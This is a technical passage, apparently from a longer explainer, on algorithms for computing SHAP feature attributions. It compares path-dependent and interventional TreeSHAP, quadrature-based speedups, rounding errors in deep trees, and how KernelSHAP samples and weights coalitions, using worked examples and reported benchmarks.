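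Yu and colleagues' algorithm, Linear TreeShap, treats the totals for the different coalition sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial and needs no such table. In the notation used here, the polynomial is the leaf output times the product of (zⱼ + oⱼy) over the path features. For the leaf with output 80, it is 80 × (1/2 + y)² = 80 × (1/4 + y + y²), and the coefficient of yᵏ is the unweighted total for coalitions of size k. Multiplying the polynomial by a factor extends the path, and dividing by that factor unwinds it.

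The speedup comes from the factor (1 + y), which represents a player with o = z = 1. Such a player never changes the value, so multiplying by (1 + y) leaves every feature's SHAP value the same. Linear TreeShap uses this factor to extend short paths to the length of longer ones. It can then add the polynomials of all the leaves below a split and apply the Shapley weights once to the sum, instead of once per leaf. This reduces the running time to O(TLD). Yu and colleagues compared the three algorithms on two datasets, using one processor core and trees of depth 2 to 18. Linear TreeShap was the fastest in every case.

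### Replacing the integral by a few points

The newest algorithms use the integral instead. At a fixed t, they don't need to track coalition sizes, because each path feature contributes a single number and removing a feature takes one division. One pass through the tree then handles all the leaves in O(L) time. The algorithms still have to choose the values of t at which to evaluate the integrand.

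Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for this, replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the function's values at n chosen points. It is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1. On a path with d distinct features, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, give the exact answer. In the fever-and-cough tree, one point is enough. Cough's average factor at t = 1/2 is 3/4, which is the value of the integral. If the tree required a third symptom, also present in half the patients who reach its split, the integrand would be (1/2 + t/2)². The midpoint would then give 0.5625 instead of the correct 0.5833, so the rule would need two points.

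*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) was the first paper to apply this rule to trees. Its algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, uses up to about D/2 points and has the same O(TLD) time complexity as Linear TreeShap.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) always uses eight points, so the work at each node no longer grows with depth. The result is exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features. Paths with more distinct features introduce some error, but in the paper's experiments it stayed below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits. Only two of the 12 test models had such paths.

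They explained 1,000 rows with each model, all built with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. On a CPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was for ten trees of depth 6, which took about three milliseconds with either method. The largest was for 1,000 trees of up to 52 levels trained on pictures of clothing, where the time fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8. On a GPU, the new method was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as an existing GPU version of TreeSHAP. The gains were larger for interactions between pairs of features, at up to 58 times on a CPU.

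Users get these speedups without changing their code. Wettenstein and colleagues report that XGBoost has replaced TreeSHAP with their method in releases after 3.2.0, and Mohammadi and colleagues confirmed that version 3.4.1 uses it on graphics processors. The SHAP package also benefits because it calls XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models.

QuadraSHAP, by Mohammadi and colleagues, chooses the number of points from the accuracy the user asks for. Before evaluating anything, it uses the factors to calculate an upper limit on the error, then picks the smallest number of points for which that limit meets the requested accuracy. This matters most for models with very long products. One of their examples is a survival model with 396,065 features, explained by comparison with 30 background patients. The exact rule needs 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient.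 For an error of at most one in a million, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the time fell to 0.36 seconds.

Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that, on trees, QuadraSHAP evaluates the same polynomials as the other two quadrature methods. Any difference in speed therefore comes mainly from the programming. Their code was faster than XGBoost's in 17 of 18 tests on one graphics processor, by a factor of about 5 on average. The factor was nearly the same when both used eight quadrature points. They attribute the difference to details such as keeping the tree in the processor's memory between calls, whereas XGBoost transfers it again each time.

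### Rounding errors in deep trees

All these algorithms would give correct results with perfect arithmetic, but computers introduce rounding errors. A simple test is to add a row's SHAP values to the base value and compare the sum with the prediction. Mohammadi and colleagues did this for random forests that classify short texts, four of which had trees 100 levels deep. The table shows the times for one of those four, a forest of 300 trees trained on film reviews, and the largest errors they report across all four.

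| Algorithm | Cost for one row | Time per row | Largest error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | O(TLD²) | 773 ms | about 10⁹ |
| Fast TreeSHAP, first version | O(TLD²) | 740 ms | about 10⁹ |
| Linear TreeShap | O(TLD) | 43 ms | about 10²⁷¹ |
| QuadraSHAP | O(TLD) | 27 ms | at most 10⁻¹³ |

A forest's class probability lies between 0 and 1, so the first three algorithms gave meaningless SHAP values here.

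TreeSHAP can lose accuracy in UNWIND, which subtracts one term from another. When two large terms nearly cancel, the result is mostly rounding error, and these errors build up over a long path. Linear TreeShap stores each polynomial as a list of its values at fixed points, and converting these values back to coefficients magnifies rounding errors. Li and colleagues found that this step can magnify errors more than 100,000 times at depth 20, and that the possible magnification grows exponentially with depth. In their tests, Linear TreeShap's error was up to 10¹⁵ times that of TreeGrad-Shap. The quadrature methods avoid both problems because every factor zⱼ + t(oⱼ − zⱼ) lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying such factors involves no cancellation.

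TreeSHAP's rounding errors are unlikely to affect a typical boosted model with trees of depth 6. In tests by Wettenstein and colleagues, TreeSHAP became unstable only beyond depth 32, and it showed no such breakdown in a forest of depth 20. Random forests are more at risk because people often grow their trees without a depth limit. Linear TreeShap can fail much sooner. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues with only ten features, the sums of its SHAP values were off by about 10 once the forest had 10,000 leaves. Anyone who uses either method on deep trees should check these sums before ranking features.

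### Exact for the game that the counts define

Lundberg and colleagues call TreeSHAP's values exact. They are exact in the sense that the algorithm samples no coalitions and, apart from rounding, returns the Shapley values of the game that the slow recursion defines. But that game depends on the covers stored in the tree, and the values it assigns to coalitions are generally not the true conditional expectations of the model's output.

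Suppose that of 100 training patients, 45 have both symptoms, 45 have neither, 5 have only a fever and 5 have only a cough. The tree splits on fever first and still returns 80 only for patients with both. If we know only that a patient has a fever, the recursion reaches the cough split, where 45 of the 50 patients have a cough, and returns 80 × 0.9 = 72, which is the correct conditional expectation. If we know only that a patient has a cough, the recursion begins at the fever split, where half of all patients go each way, and returns 80 × 0.5 = 40. The correct value is again 72, because 45 of the 50 patients with a cough have a fever, but the tree doesn't store the counts needed to calculate that share.

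For a patient with both symptoms, the base value is 36, and path-dependent TreeSHAP gives fever 38 and cough 6. The conditional and marginal value functions both give each symptom 22. Fever gets the larger TreeSHAP value only because the tree splits on it first, and cough would get the larger value if the tree split on cough first. Checking that the values add up to the prediction does not reveal this problem, since 36 + 38 + 6 = 80.

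Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, describe the hidden assumption as a Markov property along the path, meaning that the chance of taking a branch may depend on the splits above it but not on known features that the tree tests further down. They measured the resulting error on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional SHAP values. The data had five features, each pair with a correlation of 0.7, and they trained a random forest on 10,000 rows. For 1,000 new rows, TreeSHAP's relative errors, summed over the five features, averaged 3.31, or about two-thirds of the true value per feature. Relative errors can look large when the true value is close to zero, so their other measure is easier to interpret. When they picked the features with the three highest and three lowest SHAP values in each row, TreeSHAP agreed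 with the true values 86% of the time.

The paper's own estimator counts the training rows that are compatible with the known features. It had a summed error of 0.90 and agreed 94% of the time. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent but fell further behind as the correlation increased. The paper's estimator is slower because it goes through the data for every leaf, and its running time can grow exponentially with depth. For 1,000 rows of census data, it took 64 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for TreeSHAP.

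## What changes when TreeSHAP is given background data?

Interventional TreeSHAP takes the values of missing features from real rows of data instead of using the counts stored in the tree. It computes marginal SHAP values exactly for whatever background data the user supplies. Lundberg and colleagues published the algorithm without a proof, which Laberge and Pequignot later supplied in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022). Since marginal SHAP values are an average over the background rows, the algorithm only has to compute them for one explained row x and one background row z at a time.

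### One row against one background row

Each coalition now corresponds to one hybrid row of x and z. A hybrid row reaches a given leaf only if it passes every split on the path to that leaf. If both x and z pass a split, every hybrid row does too. If both fail it, no hybrid row reaches the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. If only one of them passes, the hybrid row must take its value for that feature from the one that passes.

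Let a be the number of features that must come from x, and b the number that must come from z. Now start with z and switch the features to x's values one at a time, in random order. The row reaches the leaf once all a features have switched, as long as none of the b features has. It leaves again when the first of the b features switches. A particular one of the a features completes the set if the other a − 1 switch before it and all b switch after it, which happens in (a − 1)! b! of the (a + b)! orders. The same reasoning applies to the b features, so the contributions are

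for each of the a features: + (leaf output) × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

for each of the b features: − (leaf output) × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

All other features get nothing. The sum over coalitions has disappeared, and a program can look up the factorials in a small table.

In the original fever-and-cough tree, only the leaf with output 80 matters. The table compares two patients with each of the four equally common background patients.

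| Background patient | Patient with both: fever | Patient with both: cough | Patient with fever only: fever | Patient with fever only: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither symptom | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| fever only | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| cough only | 80 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| both symptoms | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 10 | −30 |

The averages match the SHAP values found earlier. The leaf in the third row affects these values even though neither patient reaches it. A hybrid patient with the fever from x and the cough from z has both symptoms and does reach it, so a = b = 1 and each weight is 1/2. Fever gains 40 and cough loses 40. Whenever a and b are both positive, the gains and losses cancel, so the leaf only moves credit from one group of features to the other.

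A path can also split twice on the same feature. Suppose it requires an age over 40 and then an age under 60, and x is 70 while z is 30. Only x passes the first split and only z passes the second. A hybrid patient takes their age from either x or z, so they can't pass both splits, and the leaf contributes nothing.

The algorithm uses these rules to skip much of the tree. Where x and z take the same branch, it follows only that branch. Where they take different branches on a new feature, it follows both and records which row supplies the feature on each branch. Where they take different branches on a recorded feature, it follows only the branch of the row that supplies that feature. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP package's code takes time proportional to the number of nodes for each pair of rows.

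### Categories stored as several columns

Many models represent a category such as color with several yes-or-no columns, and practitioners often add up the columns' SHAP values to get a score for color. This sum depends on how many columns there are. Suppose the explained row x reaches a leaf only because of its age and two color columns, and the background row z fails the leaf's conditions on all three. Each column gets a third of the leaf's output, so color gets two thirds. If color were treated as a single feature, color and age would get half each.

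Amoukou and colleagues prove that treating the columns that encode a category as one player gives the same conditional SHAP value as the original category, while adding up the columns' separate values generally doesn't. In a simulation with one three-level category and three numerical features, the sum often had the wrong sign. Treating the columns separately also changes the SHAP values of the other features. Laberge and Pequignot adapted interventional TreeSHAP to treat such columns as one player, which the SHAP package did not support in 2022.

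### How the order of splits changes the ranking

As the previous section showed, path-dependent TreeSHAP can favor one of two interchangeable symptoms because of the order of the splits, and this carries over to the global ranking. Suppose 40% of patients have both a fever and a cough, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% only a cough. A tree splits on fever first, then on cough among the patients with a fever, and returns 80 only for patients with both. The two symptoms play the same role in the function and in the data, so they should tie in the ranking.

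The base value is 32. For a patient with both fever and cough, the marginal and conditional value functions both give each symptom a SHAP value of 24, while path-dependent TreeSHAP gives fever 36 and cough 12.

| Fever | Cough | Share of patients | Interventional: fever, cough | Path-dependent: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40% | 24, 24 | 36, 12 |
| yes | no | 10% | 4, −36 | 16, −48 |
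| no | yes | 10% | −36, 4 | −36, 4 |
| no | no | 40% | −16, −16 | −16, −16 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | | | 20.0, 20.0 | 26.0, 16.4 |

The conditional value function also produces a tie, at 22.4 each. Only the path-dependent version ranks fever above cough. Splitting on cough first would reduce the training error just as much, so the ranking could depend on the order of the columns in the data file. In a large ensemble, the effect may partly average out if different trees start with different features.

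*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives a formula that makes the cause easier to see. At each leaf, both versions compare the explained row with a mixture of background rows, and they differ only in the frequency they use for each kind of background row. Interventional TreeSHAP gets this frequency by counting rows, while path-dependent TreeSHAP multiplies the fractions along the path. On the path to the leaf with output 80, half of all patients have a fever and 80% of those also have a cough. The path-dependent version applies this 80% to patients without a fever as well, so it calculates that 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all patients have a cough but no fever, when the true figure is 10%.

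For a patient with both symptoms, fever then gets 0.4 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 36 from the comparisons in the first table. With the true frequencies, fever gets 0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 24.

### Two trees that compute the same function

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example without this symmetry. The function returns 2.03 if the second feature is negative. Otherwise it returns 1 if the first feature is negative and 2 if it is positive. Two trees compute this function: one splits on the second feature first and has three leaves, and the other splits on the first feature first and has four. Both features are negative for 33% of points, only the first is negative for 27%, only the second for 1%, and neither for 39%.

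With these numbers, the first split leaves a variance of about 0.160 in one tree and 0.158 in the other, so a training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree. For the 27% of points where only the first feature is negative, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the first feature −0.49 and the second −0.25 in the first tree, but −0.29 and −0.45 in the second tree. Interventional TreeSHAP gives −0.40 and −0.35 in both trees.

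The global SHAP ranking changes as well. Averaged over all points, the path-dependent scores of the two features are 0.33 and 0.26 in the first tree, and 0.28 and 0.31 in the second. The interventional scores are 0.34 and 0.32 for both trees. Here the feature used at the first split gets the lower path-dependent score, the opposite of the fever-and-cough example. So we can't correct the ranking by discounting the feature the tree splits on first.

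The difference would remain even with more training data. Filom and colleagues prove this by extending every threshold in a tree across the whole range of the data to form a grid. The marginal SHAP values depend on the share of the data in each grid cell. A leaf often covers several cells, and its count does not determine how the rows are divided among them. Path-dependent TreeSHAP combines the leaf counts in a different formula, and its values generally approach neither the marginal nor the conditional SHAP values as the data grow. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

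The CatBoost library's default trees are an exception to the lack of information, because they use the same split at every node of a given level. In the example with two symptoms, such a tree would split both fever branches on cough, and its four leaves would store the shares of all four kinds of patient. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would still return 36 and 12, since it processes one path at a time. Filom and colleagues give an algorithm that combines the counts across leaves and returns the exact marginal SHAP values for the whole training set, with no separate background data. It first builds a table for each tree, which takes on the order of 6ᴰD steps at depth D, or about 280,000 steps at depth 6 and 600 million at depth 10. It can then explain a row by looking up the row's leaf in each tree.

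### Why "conditional" is a misleading name

Laberge and Pequignot, like many others, call the path-dependent version "Conditional TreeSHAP". Lundberg and colleagues intended it to estimate the conditional value function, but, as explained in the previous section, knowing a feature's value changes the estimated probabilities only at splits further down the path. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the "path dependency issue".

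Suppose that every patient with a fever also has chills, and nobody else does, but the tree never splits on chills. Under the conditional value function, chills have the same SHAP value as fever, because knowing about one reveals the other. Both versions of TreeSHAP give chills exactly zero, so neither computes the conditional value here. Whether zero is the better answer is part of the dispute over value functions.

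Zhou and colleagues simulated an output that was a weighted sum of ten features, and added three features that had no effect on it. When correlated features had a correlation of 0.9, one of the unused features accounted for 5.47% of total importance under a conditional measure, but only 0.09% of the mean absolute TreeSHAP values. TreeSHAP and a marginal measure both put features 8 and 7 in the top two places, while the conditional measure ranked them ninth and eighth. Some disagreement with TreeSHAP is expected because the conditional and marginal measures are based on variance rather than absolute values. But without correlation, the TreeSHAP scores were close to both.

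Some papers, including Nadel and Wettenstein's, describe interventional TreeSHAP as more accurate, which is true for computing marginal SHAP values. For conditional values, switching to it removes the dependence on the order of splits but still doesn't account for correlations between features, so Amoukou and colleagues' estimator, described above, is a better choice.

### The cost of comparing every pair of rows

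With T trees of at most L leaves and m background rows, interventional TreeSHAP takes O(TLm) time per explained row. The path-dependent version takes O(TLD²), where D is the maximum tree depth. At depth 6, D² is 36, so with 100 background rows the interventional version takes roughly three times as long, ignoring constant factors. A smaller background sample saves time but adds noise. Filom and colleagues note that the error's variance is proportional to 1/m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many background rows and four times the computation.

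A global ranking repeats this computation for each of the n explained rows. If we explain 10,000 rows and use the same rows as background data, the algorithm processes 100 million pairs of rows in every tree.

*Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) introduces PLTreeSHAP, which processes the background data in advance instead of comparing the pairs one by one, so its running time grows with n + m rather than n × m. Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF does the same with less work per explained row.

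WOODELF relies on the fact that a row affects a leaf's contribution only through the splits it passes or fails on the path to that leaf. A path with six splits allows at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns of passes and failures, even if the background data contain millions of rows. WOODELF counts the background rows with each pattern and uses the counts to compute the average contribution for every pattern an explained row could have. It then finds each explained row's pattern at each leaf and looks up the corresponding average. In the fever-and-cough tree, all patients with both symptoms share one pattern, so WOODELF calculates their contributions of 30 and 30 only once.

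Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on a dataset of network intrusions with 127 features, using 100 XGBoost trees of depth 6. They explained about 3 million rows against 4.9 million background rows, or roughly 15 trillion pairs. They estimated that the SHAP package would need eight years. PLTreeSHAP took 44 minutes, and WOODELF took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. Few people need a background dataset of this size. Nadel and Wettenstein note that the older methods may be faster on small datasets, where building the tables takes more of the total time.

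### Deeper trees

The tables also become a problem as trees get deeper. Each feature on a path has three relevant cases: only the explained row passes, only the background row passes, or both do. (If both fail, the contribution is zero.) A path with D different features therefore has 3ᴰ combinations, which is 729 at depth 6 but about 14 million at depth 15.

*WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this growth to about 2ᴰ. If both rows pass a split, the hybrid row passes it whichever row supplies the feature. The contribution is therefore the sum of the contributions from the two cases where only one row passes, and the algorithm doesn't have to calculate it separately. Using this shortcut for every feature on the path replaces the 3ᴰ steps with about 2ᴰD, or roughly 490,000 at depth 15. WOODELF-HD also processes one leaf at a time to save memory.

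The table shows their CPU times for explaining 118,108 card transactions against 472,432 background transactions, using 100 LightGBM trees. They estimated the SHAP package's times from runs with ten background rows, and the times marked "est." from a single tree.

| Maximum depth | SHAP package (est.) | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s |
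| 9 | 61 days | 39 min | 84 s | 47 s |
| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 h | 58 min | 104 s |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 h (est.) | 36 h (est.) | 285 s |
| 18 | 173 days | out of memory | out of memory | 24 min |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | out of memory | 3 h |

WOODELF-HD took 12 minutes on a GPU at depth 21. Its running time still grows exponentially with depth, so it can be too slow for random forests with no depth limit. Nobody has found an algorithm that avoids both this growth and comparing every pair, or proved that none exists.

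### Which version the software runs

Laberge and Pequignot report that the SHAP package runs the interventional version by default when the user supplies background data. Without background data, only the path-dependent version can run. Users can easily overlook this choice because they supply the rows to be explained separately, and those rows do not serve as background data. In the 40/10/10/40 example, leaving out the background data would change a tie at 20.0 into a ranking of 26.0 to 16.4.

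Users can also choose the version by setting `feature_perturbation` to "interventional" or "tree_path_dependent". Filom and colleagues report that the package's documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 background rows in 2023, but according to Nadel and Wettenstein, the package used at most 100 rows even when the user supplied more.

Other software works differently. XGBoost's built-in routine (see the previous section) computes path-dependent values. According to its documentation, shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values and interactions, also uses a path-dependent method by default for trees and has a separate class for the interventional version. Two people can therefore get different rankings from the same model and the same rows by using different packages, so a published ranking should state whether the values are path-dependent or interventional and what background data was used.

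## How does KernelSHAP estimate SHAP values for any model?

TreeSHAP relies on the paths of a tree, so it can't be used on a neural network. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, works with any model that can take rows and return predictions, even one running on someone else's server. It calculates the value of a sample of coalitions and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

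To explain a row x with M features, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw a coalition S.
2. Combine x with each background row to build the hybrid rows for S.
3. Run the model on the hybrid rows and average the outputs to get the marginal value v(S).
4. Repeat for a few hundred or a few thousand coalitions.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from M yes-or-no columns, each showing whether one feature is in S.

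LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction with a simple linear model, already used similar steps. Its inventors chose the regression weights by rule of thumb, so the coefficients are generally not Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the coefficients Shapley values. While writing their paper, they discovered that econometricians had already published an equivalent result.

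### The Shapley kernel

A coalition's weight in the regression depends only on its size s:

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

Here C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. With four features, a one-member coalition has weight 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4, a two-member coalition 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8, and a three-member coalition 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4. Very small and very large coalitions get the largest weights because they show a feature's effect when almost none or almost all of the other features are known.

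The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the regression must fit both points exactly. The empty coalition therefore fixes the intercept at the base value, and the full coalition forces the coefficients to add up to the prediction minus the base value. In practice, software imposes these two conditions as constraints when it fits the regression to the remaining coalitions.

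KernelSHAP's estimates add up to the prediction no matter how few coalitions it uses. Checking their sum, which exposes rounding errors in TreeSHAP, therefore can't detect sampling error in KernelSHAP.

### Fever and cough by regression

In the original fever-and-cough tree, the base value is 20 and the prediction for a patient with both symptoms is 80. Knowing about either symptom alone raises the expected output by 20. Let a and b be the coefficients of fever and cough. The two one-member coalitions have equal weights, so the regression minimizes

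(20 − a)² + (20 − b)² subject to a + b = 60

Substituting b = 60 − a gives (20 − a)² + (a − 40)², which is smallest when a is halfway between 20 and 40. So a = 30 and b = 30, which are the SHAP values we found before. The fit is off by 10 for each coalition because no sum of two separate effects can reproduce a rule that requires both symptoms.

For a patient with a fever and no cough, knowing about the fever raises the expected output by 20, and knowing that there is no cough lowers it by 20. The coefficients, a for fever and b for cough, must add up to −20. Minimizing (20 − a)² + (−20 − b)² under that constraint gives a = 10 and b = −30, the same values as before.

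### Why the regression returns Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee offer a brief intuition: the Shapley formula is a difference of means, and a mean is the best least-squares summary of a set of numbers. We can make this more precise by grouping the coalitions by size. For each size s from 1 to M − 1, take the average value of the coalitions that contain feature i and subtract the average value of those that don't. Call the result dₛ. Rearranging the Shapley formula gives

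φᵢ = (1/M) × [ prediction − base value + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M₋₁ ]

For the patient with a fever and no cough, d₁ for fever is 40 − 0 = 40, so fever gets (−20 + 40)/2 = 10.

A linear regression on yes-or-no columns also compares averages with and without each feature, but without the kernel it would give some sizes far more influence than others. There are two reasons. With 20 features, there are 184,756 coalitions of size 10 and only 20 of size 1. The comparison is also more informative at size 10, where half the coalitions contain any given feature, than at size 1, where only one in 20 does. This second effect is proportional to s(M − s). The kernel divides by C(M, s) and by s(M − s), which cancels both effects, so every dₛ counts equally, as the Shapley formula requires. (The factor M − 1 is the same for every coalition and has no effect on the answer.)

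### What it costs to explain a dataset

The number of model calls is

rows explained × coalitions per row × background rows

The SHAP package uses 2M + 2,048 coalitions per row by default, or 2,088 with 20 features. Explaining 1,000 rows against 100 background rows then takes about 209 million predictions. A model that makes 100,000 predictions a second would take 35 minutes, and one that makes 1,000 a second would take 58 hours. Using all possible coalitions would take about 500 times as long.

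With up to 11 features, the default budget is larger than the number of coalitions, so the package can evaluate all of them. Its SHAP values then have no sampling error for the chosen background data.

Solving the regression usually takes little computation in comparison. Its matrix depends on the coalitions, not on the row, so software that uses the same coalitions for every row can do most of that computation once for all rows.

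### Conditional on paper, marginal in the code

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally but compute them marginally, so KernelSHAP approaches the marginal SHAP values as the number of coalitions grows. For linear models, they also give a shortcut that replaces each missing feature with its average and needs only one model call per coalition.

The regression accepts coalition values from any value function, so KernelSHAP can estimate conditional SHAP values as well as marginal ones. Olsen and Jullum (2024) use it for the conditional version in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*. In their simulations, they draw the missing features from a normal distribution conditioned on the known features. They suspect that most software uses the marginal version because the conditional one takes more computation.

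### Bias and variance

KernelSHAP samples coalitions, so two runs on the same row give different SHAP values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) separates the error into bias, which remains after averaging many runs, and variance, which is the scatter between runs.

The regression uses its sample to estimate how often each pair of features appears together and how the coalition values change with the features present. The first quantity doesn't depend on the model, so we can calculate it exactly. Covert and Lee built a second estimator that uses the exact value, and they proved that it is unbiased. They ran both estimators 250 times on one prediction from a census income model. The original estimator also had almost no bias, and its variance was much lower.

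Using the exact frequencies can make the estimate worse, for example when the model has no interactions. The ordinary regression then fits its sample perfectly and returns the correct SHAP values as soon as the sample determines all the coefficients. The unbiased version combines the exact frequencies with coalition values from a sample whose frequencies differ slightly, and this mismatch adds noise.

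Covert and Lee also tried paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. They counted the samples each estimator needed to reach the same accuracy, for 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table shows these counts as multiples of the best estimator's count.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
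|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times as fast. The case for using the unbiased version in practice looks very weak.

Covert and Lee left open whether the original estimator is strictly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, answer that it can't be, because there is always some chance that the sample contains too few different coalitions to determine the coefficients, which leaves no single estimate to average. This hardly matters with a reasonable sample size. More usefully, they also show that for large samples the errors are approximately normal, with a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes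 four times as many coalitions. In a test with four features, their formula for the standard deviation was already accurate at 256 draws.

### Deciding when to stop

The square-root rule lets the algorithm choose the number of coalitions while it runs. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimated SHAP values falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the row's largest and smallest SHAP values. They estimate the standard deviations by comparing results from separate batches of coalitions within the same run.

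The rule also predicts how many coalitions a run will need. If the largest standard deviation is 4% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 16 times as many, or 16,000. In tests, these forecasts were somewhat too high early in a run and became more accurate as it continued.

This is much better than a fixed default, which may be wasteful for one model and inadequate for another. But the criterion is relative to the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values, so two features whose values differ by less than 1% of that gap can still be ranked in the wrong order.

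### Why pairing works

Suppose fever and cough together add c points to a prediction, and neither adds anything alone. With paired sampling, the regression's SHAP estimates depend only on the difference between each coalition's value and its complement's. If a coalition contains both symptoms, the difference is c. If it contains only one, the other is in the complement, so neither value includes the c points and the difference is 0. If it contains neither, the difference is −c.

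The difference therefore rises by c with each symptom in the coalition, so a linear regression can fit it perfectly. The fit gives each symptom c/2, its correct share of the interaction.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this holds for any number of features, as long as the value function has no interactions among three or more. Paired KernelSHAP is then exact once the sample determines the coefficients, which takes as few as M − 1 suitable pairs. With 20 features, 38 coalitions plus the empty and full ones would be enough, instead of about a million. With a three-way interaction of size c, the difference is −c when none of the three features are present, 0 when one or two are, and c when all three are, and no straight line fits those values.

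They also compare KernelSHAP with an older method that adds the features one at a time in a random order, then repeats the process in reverse. One order and its reverse are enough for exact values if there are only two-way interactions. When a few features have complicated interactions among themselves but none with the rest, the older method still gives exact values for the rest, whereas KernelSHAP spreads the error over all the features. In an example with five features, KernelSHAP estimated the first SHAP value as −0.859 after 100 paired draws, when the correct value was −0.815. The older method got it right with one order and its reverse, though it was far off for the three features with complicated interactions.

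With M features, each order and its reverse requires about 2M coalition values, while a pair of coalitions requires two. In a test with ten features, sampling orders was less noisy than KernelSHAP for the same number of draws, but noisier for the same number of coalition values. Mayer and Wüthrich conclude that neither method is clearly better.

### How the SHAP package picks its coalitions

Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46 of the SHAP package uses only part of its budget for random sampling. The package starts with the smallest and largest coalitions. If the budget is large enough that sampling would be expected to draw every coalition of a given size at least once, the package includes them all and moves on to the next smallest and next largest sizes. With ten features and a budget of 100, it includes all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 and samples the other 80. It includes all coalitions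 of sizes 2 and 8 only if the budget is at least 268. With 20 features and the default budget, it includes all 420 coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 18 and 19, which leaves 1,668 draws for the roughly one million coalitions of sizes 3 to 17.

The package samples coalitions in pairs, except for those that contain exactly half of the features. Olsen and Jullum could not tell whether this exception was deliberate. Pairing these coalitions as well made the estimates more accurate.

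Olsen and Jullum also found unnecessary noise in the weights. If the package draws one coalition three times and another of the same size once, the first gets three times the weight, although both should count the same. They replace the number of draws with its expected value, given that the coalition was drawn at least once. Without pairing, this expected value is proportional to p/(1 − (1 − p)ᴸ), where p is the chance of drawing the coalition and L is the number of draws.

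With both changes, their version needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the package to reach the same accuracy. In one simulation with ten mildly correlated features, it needed 250 coalitions to match the accuracy the package reached with 500. They tested the changes on conditional SHAP values, but the changes also apply to marginal values because they affect only how coalitions are chosen and weighted.

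Even the improved version can need many coalitions. In a simulation with 20 features, where SHAP values averaged at least 0.7 in absolute value, reducing the average error to between 0.003 and 0.01 took about 2,000 to 300,000 coalitions. Stronger correlations required more. The package's default would be at the bottom of that range.

### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their kernel weights. Musco and Witter (2024) argue in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that this favors the smallest and largest coalitions too strongly. Leverage is a standard measure of how much a regression depends on each data point, and sampling by leverage is a well-understood way to approximate a large regression with a small one.

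Calculating leverage normally requires going through every data point, which is impossible with 2ᴹ coalitions. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition of size s has leverage 1/C(M, s), so the total leverage is the same for each size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to M − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, it draws size 1 or 19 about 11% of the time, compared with 30% under the kernel weights. The regression then adjusts each coalition's weight for its chance of being drawn.

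This comes with a guarantee. For a fixed small chance of failure, a number of coalitions proportional to M log M + M/ε brings the regression's squared error, measured over all coalitions, within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. From this, Musco and Witter derive a limit on the error in the SHAP values themselves:

sum of squared errors ≤ ε × γ × sum of squared SHAP values

The number γ measures how much the best linear fit leaves unexplained relative to how much it explains. It is zero for a model without interactions, and in their experiments the estimates got worse as γ rose.

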